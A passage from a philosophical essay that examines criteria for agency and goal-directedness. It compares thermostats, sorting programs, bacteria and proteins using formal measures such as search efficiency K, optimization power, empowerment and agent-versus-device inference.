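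Barandiaran and colleagues trace all three conditions to one kind of organisation. An agent is a network of processes in which each depends on another and helps to keep another going, and any of them would run down without the others. The agent also changes its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help to maintain the network. A bacterium that swims towards food qualifies. The thermostat doesn't, because it won't fall apart if the room gets cold, and neither does the sorting program, which continues to exist even if it sorts a list badly. Being alive is sufficient for agency on this account but not necessary, since a self-sustaining pattern of habits might qualify.

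Mistakes are a problem for the account. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. This doesn't help to maintain the bacterium, so on a strict reading of the definition it doesn't count as an action at all, even a bad one. A more sensible definition would require only that the bacterium's way of steering usually helps. But then we have to specify a period and surroundings, and the natural choice is those in which the steering evolved. That brings back some of the history that the account was meant to avoid.

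The standards of survival and natural selection can also conflict. Some strains of *E. coli* carry genes that kill the cell when a virus infects it, which keeps the virus from spreading to the cell's relatives. The cell's death is a complete failure by the standard of staying in existence but a success by Millikan's standard.

### An observer's successful interpretation

Under Dennett's intentional stance, if we can predict a system well by assuming that it has certain goals and beliefs, those goals provide the standard for which option is better. He is willing to credit even a thermostat with a few simple beliefs and desires. Knowing that it "wants" the room at 20°C lets us predict that it will turn on the heating when someone opens a window, whatever it is made of.

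In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Michael Levin assesses a system partly by how we can change its behavior. We have to rebuild a clock to change what it does, but we can set a new target on a thermostat's dial, train a dog, and reason with a person.

This proposal excludes the function U introduced at the start of the section, because U predicts nothing: we can't write it down until we know what the system will do. "The ball wants to be low" does predict something, but no more than elementary physics does.

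*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) reads the intentional stance as implying that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) likewise concludes that goal-directedness isn't an objective measure and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. This is less worrying than it sounds, because an observer who chooses the model doesn't choose how well it fits. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott (2024) quantifies how useful it is to predict a system's behaviour by treating it as goal-directed.

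A more serious difficulty is that a good interpretation can hide failures. The thermostat with crossed wires heats hot rooms and leaves cold ones alone, so we predict it best by assuming it wants extreme temperatures. Judged by that goal, it works very well. We can call it broken only by appealing to the purposes of its owner or maker.

| Source of the standard | Thermostat | Sorting program | Bacterium |
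|---|---|---|---|
| Designer or user | Yes: the chosen temperature | Yes: a list in order | No, unless someone engineered it |
| Selection or learning | Yes for Millikan, through its maker; no reasons of its own for Dretske | Same as the thermostat | Yes for Millikan; no reasons of its own for Dretske |
| Staying in existence | No | No | Yes |
| Successful interpretation | Yes, barely | Yes, if the goal helps to predict the result | Yes |

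At least two sources supply a standard in each case, so if any source is enough, all three cases satisfy the clause. Someone who wants the bacterium to satisfy it but not the two devices must require the third source and justify that requirement.

### Whether a goal has to be the system's own

Jaeger offers such a reason. An organism makes itself, in that its parts keep producing one another. In a cell, metabolism produces proteins and fats. The proteins fold into working shapes only because conditions inside the cell are right, and those conditions depend on a membrane and pumps made of the same proteins and fats. The organism's first goal is to keep this process going, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm gets its instructions, objective and data from people, so Jaeger concludes that it always acts on someone else's behalf or doesn't act at all. He infers that algorithms aren't agents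 and have nothing like animal or human cognition.

The contrast is real, but the inference to cognition is weak. Jaeger himself says that bacteria have natural agency and that such agency requires no cognition. So having goals of one's own isn't enough for cognition, and he would have to show that it is necessary.

Ordinary cases suggest that a goal need not be one's own for pursuing it to take thought. A translator may have no interest in the contract her employer gives her, but she thinks hard about which word to use. Jaeger could say that she has made the task her own by accepting it, perhaps because she needs to earn a living. But suppose a hypnotist gave her the wish to translate the contract, and she weighs the words exactly as she would have otherwise. The work still takes thought, even though the wish may not be hers in any deep sense.

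The bacterium also probably doesn't set its own goals in the sense the argument needs. It never adopted survival as an aim or considered another one. Natural selection gave it receptors for certain chemicals, much as a programmer gives a chess program a value for bishops. Unlike the program, the bacterium keeps itself alive by succeeding. That gives it a stake in the outcome, but doesn't make its selection among directions any more intelligent.

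Jaeger accepts that software can imitate self-production. Patterns in some simulated worlds build copies of themselves, and operations in some formal systems rewrite the program's own rules. He doubts that an imitation would be alive or capture everything an organism can do, partly because computers, unlike cells, separate software from hardware. If so, self-production isn't enough to give a system real goals, and the argument also relies on what the system is made of.

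The origin of a goal matters much more for whose interests a selection serves. Crook describes a video recommendation network that its developers trained to maximise the time people spend watching. Crook rates it highly for goal-directedness because its training fits everything it does to that one objective, but lower for autonomy because it acts only when a user prompts it. Crook calls a system adversarial to a person if it behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on that person acting against their own considered goals. If a viewer wants to go to bed, the video most likely to keep them watching may be the worst one to recommend for their own interests.

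Suppose the company retrained the network to maximise how many users say the next day that they spent their time well. The network would serve different interests and recommend different videos, but it could still predict and compare the results of its recommendations in the same way. If its selection was cognitive after the change, it is hard to see why it wasn't before.

It does seem to matter whether the standard has any influence inside the system. A chess program's scores came from its programmers, but those scores affect which move it plays. A stone that makes a good doorstop meets somebody's standard without using that standard. The sorting program is in between, since it checks whether two neighbours are in order but never checks how close the whole list is to being sorted.

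### A system that changes its own goals

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) try to define a system that sets its own norms. They distinguish four levels of agency: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and having laws of one's own that help determine what one does. Their definition is meant to capture the fourth level, whereas an ordinary thermostat reaches only the first.

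The model has a lower level of physical quantities x, such as the strengths of connections in a neural network, and an upper level of functions X. The lower level completely determines these functions, so X = b(x) for some fixed rule b. If the next physical state depends on x and X, we can replace X with b(x) and describe everything using x alone, so the upper level adds nothing to the explanation.

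Ohmura and colleagues therefore add a list c, which specifies how to combine the functions into an equation. The lower level adjusts x to reduce the error, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation. A separate rule P changes c, which changes the equation that the system works to satisfy.

For example, let X₁ multiply a number by x₁, let X₂ add x₂ to it, and start with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3:

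1. The list c specifies the equation X₁X₂ = X₂X₁, which says that the order of the two operations makes no difference.
2. For an input d, the left side gives 2(d + 3) = 2d + 6 and the right side gives 2d + 3. The error is 3.
3. The lower level reduces x₁ to 1. Both sides now give d + 3, so the error is zero and the system settles.
4. P changes the equation to X₁X₁ = X₂. The left side gives d and the right side gives d + 3, so there is an error again.
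5. The lower level starts adjusting again, and settles when x₂ reaches 0.

At step 4 the system starts to act although x₁ and x₂ haven't changed and nothing outside has disturbed it. Ohmura and colleagues equate this with an agent beginning an action and say P plays the role of "I".

The definition requires at least two upper-level functions, since one alone leaves nothing to compare. It also requires a lower level that reduces the error, and a rule P that doesn't depend on x. Without P the equation never changes, and the upper level becomes redundant again. The goals are relations between functions rather than fixed quantities like 20°C, because Ohmura and colleagues think scales of measurement depend on social agreement and a system can't set them for itself.

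None of this requires an open future. The list c has to be stored physically, and if we include it in the system's state, x and c together can follow one deterministic rule. An ordinary program could run the whole model, with a programmer choosing P. Jaeger would presumably say that the program's goals still came indirectly from the programmer.

The model also doesn't explain why satisfying one equation is better than satisfying another. Ohmura and colleagues admit it isn't yet clear how a system determines "meaningful" goals internally, though they still think their model can meet Barandiaran and colleagues' normativity condition. But P could go through the possible equations in alphabetical order. The system would then generate its own goals and pursue each efficiently, like a thermostat with a clockwork motor turning its dial, but it would make no difference to the system whether it reached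 them.

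## Measuring selection against chance

Once we fix a standard, we can measure how much better than chance a system does by it. Chis-Ciure and Levin do this with a number, K, which compares the resources a system uses to reach its goal with those a blind searcher would use. K doesn't depend on whether a deterministic system could have done otherwise, because the alternatives come from a description of the task. Newell and Simon did something similar when they credited their equation solver with avoiding a long search.

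### Problem spaces

Chis-Ciure and Levin describe a task as a problem space, P = (S, O, C, E, H). For a program that puts three numbers in ascending order, the parts are:

- S is the set of states that matter to the task, including the starting states and the goal states. Here the states are the six possible orders.
- O is the set of operators, or moves, which take the system from one state to another. Each has a cost, such as time or energy. The program can swap the first two numbers or the last two, and each swap costs one unit.
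- C is the set of constraints, which lists the moves that are impossible in each state. Here it is empty.
- E gives each state a number for how good or bad it is, by objectives inherent to the system. Counting the pairs in the wrong order would work here, if we accept that objective as the program's own.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps the system looks ahead. For this program it is one at most.

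The blind searcher makes a random walk. In each state it picks one of the allowed moves, all with the same probability, until it happens to reach a goal. If τ_blind is its average total cost and τ_agent is the system's, then:

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent)

If K is 0, the system does no better than chance. If K is 1, it reaches the goal with a tenth of the resources the blind searcher uses, and if K is 2, with a hundredth. One unit of K is about 3.32 bits.

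K can add up across independent stages, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose a lock has two dials with 100 settings each and opens only when both are right. Random guessing takes 10,000 tries on average. A burglar who has narrowed each dial to ten settings and guesses among those needs 100. This cuts the number of tries by a factor of 10 for each dial, so K is 1 + 1 = 2.

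This works only if the overall cost ratio is the product of the stages' ratios. If she opens two separate one-dial locks in turn, the costs add instead. The blind cost is 200 and hers is 20, so K is 1 for the whole job.

E affects K only by determining which states are goals, and H doesn't affect K. In Drescher's terms, a choice machine and a situation-action machine have the same K if they make the same moves at the same cost. So a high K is evidence that a system selects well, but not that it compares options.

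Chis-Ciure and Levin grant that K doesn't automatically amount to cognition in Adams's full sense, which requires internal states that represent things and can be wrong. But they also ask what cognition is, if not what they have measured, and suggest looking for the mark of the cognitive in search efficiency.

### A list, a ball and a protein

Chis-Ciure and Levin calculate that K is about 2 for an amoeba and 21 for a regenerating flatworm. The three calculations below are not theirs, but they use the same formula.

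The six orders of three numbers form a ring, because each order is one swap away from two others. On a ring of six, a random walker that starts k steps from its goal needs k(6 − k) steps on average, so random swapping takes an average of 5 swaps from one step away, 8 from two and 9 from three. The average over all six starting orders is (0 + 5 + 5 + 8 + 8 + 9)/6 = 35/6, or about 5.83. The sorting program, bubble sort, always takes a shortest route, so its average is (0 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 3)/6 = 1.5. K is log₁₀(5.83/1.5), or about 0.59.

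Suppose a ball starts at the top of a slope, ten cells above the bottom. A blind walker can only step down from the top cell, but anywhere else it steps up or down with equal probability. If the top is n cells above the bottom, the walker takes n² steps on average to get down, which is 100 here. The ball takes 10, so K = 1.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992) gives a standard illustration of why it can't find that shape by blind search. If each of the chain's 100 bonds can take three positions, there are 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take 5 × 10³⁴ seconds, or about 10²⁷ years. Real proteins fold in seconds or less. If this protein folds in one second, K is about 35.

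A rule-following program therefore passes the test, which may please anyone who thinks that sorting involves selection. But the ball also passes, with a higher score than the program, and the protein's score exceeds the flatworm's by 14 orders of magnitude.

Zwanzig and colleagues show that a small energy penalty for each wrong bond is enough to bring the protein's folding time down to about a second. They compare this with Richard Dawkins's example of a monkey that types at random until it produces "Methinks it is like a weasel". The monkey would need about 10⁴⁰ keystrokes, but only a few thousand if it couldn't change letters that were already correct. That reduction gives a K of more than 36. The monkey is still typing at random, so the selection comes from whatever protects the correct letters.

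### Ways to exclude them

Chis-Ciure and Levin could accept the protein as cognitive, since they treat intelligence as a matter of degree and allow that cognition may begin with molecular networks or even materials. Someone who wants to use K to separate cognitive systems from the rest needs a way to exclude the protein.

They could require that the goal be the system's own, which neither the ball's nor the protein's seems to be. But then the ball and the protein are excluded because of where their goals come from, and K plays no part in excluding them.

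One could also object that a ball can't roll uphill by itself. C should exclude physically impossible moves, and rolling uphill looks like one of them. The blind walker would then have only one allowed move in each cell, so it would also take ten steps, and K would be 0.

This correction is natural, but it can exclude too much. Given the state of its circuits, the sorting program can't make a wrong swap either. If C excludes everything that a complete physical description rules out, the blind searcher has to copy any deterministic system exactly, and K is 0 for all of them. So a deterministic system can show selection on this measure only under a description that leaves other moves open.

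Chis-Ciure and Levin define C by limits at the scale of the system they are studying, such as the tension in a cell's surface, as well as by fundamental physics. That is sensible, but someone still has to justify the scale, just as List has to justify describing people by their beliefs and options. Defining C this way still doesn't exclude the protein, because random thermal motion can twist a correct bond into a wrong position.

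A more promising reply is to require the system to succeed despite new obstacles. Chis-Ciure and Levin include "unforeseen obstacles" in their definition of intelligence, and model them as forbidden moves that the system discovers only when they come within its horizon. The ball does badly on this test because it stays stuck if it lodges in a hollow halfway down, whereas a random walker eventually climbs out.

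The protein does much better. *Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) reports that a given protein reaches the same structure whether a cell makes it, a chemist synthesises it, or someone unfolds it and lets it refold. Many proteins still fold after a rearrangement that moves the beginning of the chain to its end. This is close to James's "fixed end" and "varying means". The sorting program also copes with some interference. If someone swaps two numbers while it is running, it puts them in order on a later pass.

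*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses a stricter kind of novelty, testing AI systems in environments they have not seen before. It counts the actions a system needs to solve an environment and compares the count with a human baseline instead of a random one. Because the system has to work out what to do in each new environment, it is harder to succeed with a stored answer.

Success on first contact with a problem counts only if the problem differs in kind from earlier ones, since a ball can roll down a slope it has never been on and a program can sort a list it has never been given. Someone then has to decide which kinds of problem a system should be able to handle.

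### Choosing the blind searcher

Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K is "only as good as the null model", meaning the blind searcher. They require the blind searcher to have the same allowed moves and costs as the system. This prevents some unfair comparisons, but it doesn't determine what the moves and costs are. Even for three numbers, there are several reasonable choices:

| Description of the task | Blind cost | Program's cost | K |
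|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring swaps only, ascending order | 5.83 | 1.5 | 0.59 |
| The blind searcher alternates between the two swaps | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.22 |
| Swapping the first and last numbers is also allowed | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.48 |
| Descending order also counts as sorted | 1.33 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Each comparison costs as much as a swap | 5.83 | 5.83 | 0 |

The searcher in the second row swaps the first two numbers, then the last two, then the first two again, until the list is in order. It chooses each swap without looking at the numbers, but it moves around the ring in one direction, so it never undoes its last move. Its K is 0.37 against the random swapper. More than half of bubble sort's K of 0.59 therefore comes from never undoing the last move, which requires no knowledge of the numbers.

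In the third row, an extra move is available. The blind searcher does better with it, while the program does not use it. In the fourth row, the task has two solutions instead of one, so a blind searcher finds a solution sooner.

The count in the last row includes each time the program looks at the numbers, even in the final pass, when it finds nothing to change. The program's average count then equals the random swapper's, and K falls to 0. This is harsh, because the random swapper's count includes nothing for finding out that the list is in order. But anyone calculating K has to decide whether to count looking.

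K also changes with the size of the task, even when the program and its rule stay the same. If a list of ten numbers is one swap from being sorted, bubble sort needs one swap. A random swapper needs 3,628,799 on average, one fewer than the number of possible orders, because it usually makes other swaps first, which move the list further from sorted order. K is then about 6.6, compared with 0.7 for a three-number list that is also one swap from sorted.

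Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K controls for task difficulty because the blind cost grows with difficulty. In this example, the score rises because the blind cost grows.

The ball's K is just as sensitive. If the slope continues for another ten cells above the ball, the blind walker can wander up there and needs 300 steps on average. K rises to about 1.5, although the ball rolls down the same ten cells as before. If the slope has no top, the blind walker's average is infinite, and so is K.

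For proteins, the differences are enormous. Ivankov and Finkelstein say that each amino acid has at least two possible shapes, that an experiment suggests ten on average, and that Levinthal originally assumed a hundred. For a chain of 100 amino acids that tries a new shape every picosecond and folds in one second, these figures give K values of about 18, 88 and 188. Karplus (1997) uses 10⁷⁰ shapes at 10⁻¹¹ seconds each, which gives 59 for the same folding time.

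Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge the difficulty. For a small piece of brain tissue, they ask whether the random walk should move through connection strengths, firing rates or entire sequences of electrical spikes, and they say each choice changes the number of states by orders of magnitude. They think it is a virtue of K that researchers who use it have to state such choices openly, and they recommend choices that underestimate intelligence. This is good advice, and it makes K useful for comparing two systems on one agreed task, such as two sorting programs run on the same lists against the same random swapper. But comparing a flatworm with a protein also means comparing the assumptions made about each.

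### Optimization power

An older measure scores only the result of a search, not the resources used to find it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, proposed it in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to count them. If there are N outcomes and n of them are at least as good as the one the system achieved, the system's optimization power is log₂(N/n) bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a system that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes has log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of optimization power.

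When bubble sort puts three numbers in order, it reaches the best of six possible outcomes, so its optimization power is log₂6, or about 2.58 bits. A random swapper that keeps going until the list is in order also gets 2.58 bits, although its K is 0. Optimization power measures how small a target the system hit, and K measures how efficiently it got there. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects that his measure ignores the number of trials and mostly reflects the size of the problem space. K accounts for the number of trials but, as the list of ten numbers shows, it still mostly reflects the size of the problem space.

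Optimization power also needs a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count of outcomes with the probability of doing at least as well by default, for example if the system does nothing. If half of all lists arrive already sorted, a sorted list counts as only one bit of optimization. One commenter argues that finding the right default is the whole problem. It is easier to get a taco in Berkeley than in a desert, so the default has to reflect how hard each outcome is to achieve in each place. That is close to what the measure was meant to reveal.

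A coin that always lands heads scores one bit per toss if we prefer heads, but Yudkowsky sees no need to say that it wants to land heads. He thinks talking about optimization is useful when we can't predict a system's steps in detail but can predict where it will end up, even after a disturbance. By this test, a folding protein qualifies, and so does sorting a million numbers, since hardly anyone could say what the list will look like after the thousandth swap.

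Yudkowsky admits that the test depends on what the observer knows. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as bits of optimization in a single field. This definition would exclude bubble sort and the protein because each achieves only one kind of result. But there is a limit to how general a system can be.

### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published a theorem about search methods that learn how good an option is only by trying it. They proved that all such methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, as long as none tries the same option twice. Random search is one of these methods, so none of the others beats chance on average.

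Suppose a player may open two of three boxes, each of which either holds a coin or is empty. There are eight possible arrangements of coins. Whichever box she opens first, it holds a coin in four of them. In the other four, whichever box she opens next holds a coin in two. So she finds at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements, whatever her rule for choosing boxes, even if the rule is designed to avoid coins.

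Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, makes the same point with two programs that search for low ground, one by going downhill and the other by going uphill. Over all possible landscapes, the two programs find equally low ground on average. A similar theorem about learning implies that a scientist who picks the theory that does worst on new data will, on average over all possible worlds, predict as well as one who picks the theory that does best.

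Wolpert doesn't believe that all problems are equally likely. He uses the theorem to separate a method from the world it works in. If P(f) is the probability of meeting problem f, then the average performance of method A is:

Σ P(f) × (performance of A on f), summed over all problems f

A method does well if it performs best on the problems that are most likely to occur in the world. Wolpert adds that saying some problems are more likely than others doesn't show that a method does well, because it might do badly on the likely ones.

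The theorem holds for a set of equally likely problems only if shuffling the values among the options of any problem always gives another problem in the set, as Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Real landscapes don't meet this condition, since neighbouring points usually have similar heights and shuffling would put peaks next to pits. Igel and Toussaint think that practical classes of problems are unlikely to meet it. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that there are no such theorems for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases.

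*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) therefore recommends first asking whether the problems of interest include every possible function. The problems living things face almost certainly don't. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) describes evolution as a search that almost certainly exploits structure in its landscape.

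So a search can still select better than chance under the theorem, but the claim that it does is incomplete until someone says on which problems. The same point applies to bubble sort, although the theorem doesn't cover it because bubble sort can read the whole list. Bubble sort beats a random swapper because its users want ascending order. If they picked one of the six orders at random and didn't tell the program which, its result would be right one time in six, the same as a random guess.

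Similarly, a bacterium that steers toward sugar does better than one that tumbles at random if the sugar is food. If the sugar were poisonous, the same steering would make it do worse.

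## Measuring what a system could do and whether it acts for a goal

K takes a system's possible moves from a description of its task and assumes that the system has a goal. Other formal work tries to measure how many different results a system could bring about and to test whether it acts for a goal.

### Counting the options

Counting a system's actions isn't enough, because several actions may have the same result. Someone with a hundred light switches that aren't connected to anything has no control over the lights. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, therefore count the results that a system can tell apart. They call their measure empowerment and define it for a system that takes a sequence of actions, A, and then gets a sensor reading, S:

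E = max I(A; S), over all probability distributions of A

I(A; S) is the amount of information, in bits, that the reading gives about the actions. The maximum is its highest value over all ways of assigning probabilities to the possible actions, which engineers call the capacity of a channel. If each action always produces the same reading, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the actions can produce.

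Suppose a robot on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. In the open, one step can leave it in any of five squares, so its empowerment is log₂5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, it can end up in only three squares, so its empowerment is 1.58 bits. If walls surround it, every action leaves it in the same square and its empowerment is 0.

The formula handles determinism by ignoring the robot's actual policy. If the robot always moves north, its next position gives no information about its action, because the action was already certain. Using the robot's own policy would therefore give any deterministic system a score of zero in every fully specified state. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues instead imagine an agent with "free will" (their quotation marks), whose actions don't depend on the state of the system.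 This resembles applying Pearl's method to the five-and-ten problem, where the program treats its own action as set from outside.

A deterministic robot can therefore have 2.32 bits of empowerment, but so can a robot that moves at random. The sorting program has one bit at each comparison because swapping and not swapping produce different lists. Empowerment measures the available options but doesn't show whether anything selects among them. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) accordingly uses the maximising mixture of actions to score a person's situation, not to predict what the person will do.

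In *Empowerment*, a survey of this work, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) distinguish a system's actual empowerment from its own estimate, which depends on its model of the world. The woman behind the jammed door overestimates her empowerment. They also discuss the hypothesis that organisms without a specific goal behave as if maximising their empowerment, but say the work so far doesn't establish it. An organism that did this would be selecting among actions, but we would learn that from its behaviour, not its empowerment score.

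Empowerment also depends on what the system can sense. Klyubin and colleagues add a box that the robot can push. If the robot senses only its own position, its empowerment over five steps is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box. If it also senses the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the robot can now distinguish results that differ only in where the box ends up. This is reasonable for measuring control that a system could use, but less suitable for measuring its alternatives. A deaf man who could throw a stone through a window behind him has that option even if he would never find out what he hit.

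*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses another restriction, counting only the sequences of actions that a system has the resources to carry out. In two steps the robot could reach 13 squares in the open, but only five if its battery has charge for just one move. The alternatives clause needs some such restriction, since the robot couldn't make a move it can't power.

### Goal-seeker or device

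Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. On one, the system is a device that responds to its inputs by a rule. On the other, it is an agent that picks actions to reach a goal. If the two explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

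M_g is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a goal-seeker, averaged over the goals it might have. M_d is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over the rules it might follow.

Orseau and colleagues tested this with a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move depends only on what is in front of it and its last move. That gives 24 possible situations with four moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ deterministic rules. An agent has one of the balloons as its goal and takes the shortest route to it, apart from occasional mistakes. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

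| Behaviour | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Going in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 250 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

Neither explanation predicts the random path well, so the last result is weak evidence that the triangle is a device.

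The result can depend heavily on which goals the test allows. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. If the test allows agents to change goals along the way, the odds are about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle is an agent, but if it doesn't, they are about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device.

A deterministic system may or may not count as an agent on this test. Orseau and colleagues say that the thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They also discuss the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. This network maps a position to a move without searching, and describing its rule would take a long list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. So a situation-action machine can count as an agent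 on this test, even though it doesn't choose in Drescher's sense.

They don't apply the test to a sorting program, but the test would probably classify bubble sort as a device. If ten numbers start in reverse order, any of nine swaps would be a good first step towards sorting them. Assuming that the program's goal is to sort the list quickly therefore gives its actual first swap a probability of only one in nine, while the program's rule, which is also short, predicts that swap with certainty.

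The comparison resembles List's two descriptions of a chess computer, one with options and scores and the other with only a map from positions to moves, and it has a similar problem. In the most general version of the test, a device can follow any rule that a computer could carry out, and shorter rules get more weight. One such rule is "work out which action best serves this goal, and do it", so the device explanation need never be more than a fixed amount longer than the agent explanation, however much the system seems to pursue a goal. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. That makes the device explanation less attractive for a chess program, but someone has to decide how large the penalty should be. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result is relative to an observer.

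The tests in *Agents and Devices* used only small grids, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* attempts a related approach in more complex environments. Even in a larger environment, the test would still be limited because it considers only what the system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe does what an agent would do if it wanted to stop the water.

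### Changing what the actions do

To exclude the rock, one can ask what would happen if the pipe were wider. The rock would stay the same size, whereas a plumber who knew about the change would use a bigger plug. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition on this difference, counting a system as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition of functional agency on that work.

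Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

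If the mouse goes left, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse ends up on the side it didn't choose with probability 0.75. Its chance of getting the cheese is then 0.3 if it goes right and 0.7 if it goes left. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the ice will switch to going left, and the switch is evidence that it was going right in order to get the cheese.

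This change doesn't affect empowerment. The mouse's position gives about 0.19 bits of information about its choice in both cases, because a choice that usually has the opposite effect is just as informative as one that usually has the intended effect.

Kenton and colleagues use further interventions to find out what the mouse wants. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it cares about its position only as a means. If its choice has no effect on anything, it should also stop adjusting to where the cheese is. They prove that such experiments correctly identify a system's decisions and goals given certain assumptions, including that agents choose the best policy after every change. Real mice don't always do this, so a failure to adapt might mean that the mouse has no goal, or only that it is slow to learn.

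A deterministic system can pass the test, because the test compares what a system does under different conditions. But Kenton and colleagues don't count an existing thermostat as an agent. If someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still turns it on when the room is cold. The designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about a policy learned by trial and error. Once training stops, the policy usually won't adapt, but training under the changed conditions would have produced a different one.

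Taken on its own, the sorting program also fails. Suppose someone alters the computer so that the instruction to swap two numbers leaves them alone, and the instruction to leave them alone swaps them. The program will put the list in descending order and then keep issuing swap instructions forever. A programmer who knew about the alteration would have reversed the comparison, so the program and its programmer together pass.

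A chess program that searches does better. If someone gives it new rules for how knights move, it immediately works out different moves. One could object that editing the rules creates a new program, whereas telling a person about a change doesn't create a new person. A thermostat with a switch for heating or cooling makes this harder to settle. Flipping the switch makes it behave correctly with the altered heater, but it is unclear whether this gives the thermostat information about the change or turns it into a different thermostat.

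The thermostat and the chess program still differ, because the thermostat's designer prepared a response for each position of the switch, whereas the chess program can work out a response to rules that its programmer never considered. If the test requires adapting to effects nobody planned for, it favours choice machines. But then it measures how widely a system can adapt, which is a matter of degree, and Kenton and colleagues' definition sets no minimum.

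### Actions that nothing outside could predict

The tests so far assume that we already know what the system is and which of its outputs are actions. In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) tries to define both within a simple artificial universe made of cells. The cells change from one moment to the next by a fixed law, which may be deterministic or involve chance. Everything that happens in this universe follows the law, so an action cannot be an exception to it.

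Biehl starts from how people use the word "action". They once thought lightning was something Zeus did, and stopped when they understood how it worked. He thinks people still attribute actions to animals because nervous systems are complicated and hidden from view. If we could follow every process in a brain, what the person did might seem no more like an action than an apple falling.

His definition makes this exact without depending on how clever the observer is. An entity acts at time t if there is another possible history of the universe in which:

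1. an entity occupies the same cells at time t;
2. everything outside those cells is exactly the same at time t;
3. the two entities differ at the next moment.

For example, two sealed chess computers might stand in identical rooms. Because their memories differ, one is about to move a bishop and the other a knight. No one could tell from anything in either room outside the computers which move is coming, so both moves are actions, even if the computers are completely deterministic.

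This gives a deterministic system alternatives, but they differ from the ones List wants. List holds the agent's psychological state fixed and lets the physical details vary, while Biehl holds the surroundings fixed and lets anything inside the entity vary, including what a person believes and wants. On Biehl's definition, a woman who was determined to walk could still have taken the bus, because someone who seemed just like her from outside might have taken it.

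Random events are also a problem, because nobody can predict them, yet Biehl doesn't want to call them actions. He relies on his definition of an entity to exclude them. Roughly, every part of an entity must make every other part more probable, as an arm makes it more likely that the rest of a body is there. An event unconnected with anything else can't be part of such a pattern. But Biehl admits that a soap bubble meets this condition. If two bubbles look the same from outside and the air inside one is about to make it wobble, the wobble may well count as an action. He calls the definition deliberately weak and leaves goals for later work, so it can't by itself separate choosing from being hard to predict.

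### Systems that change their own rules

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, look at how a system processes its inputs. They argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide, since a better poker player may lose through bad luck and two systems with the same results may work very differently. They divide systems into three classes, where I is the input, R is the response and ε is random error:

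- Class I: R = αI + ε. The system reacts immediately and has no memory. It may strengthen or weaken its input by a factor α, but we could recover the input from the response, apart from the error.
- Class II: R = T[I] + ε. The system transforms its input in a way that we can't reverse, and it may use a memory of earlier inputs, but the rule T never changes.
- Class III: R = T[I] + ε, but T changes after each response according to a further rule, G, which depends on T and R.

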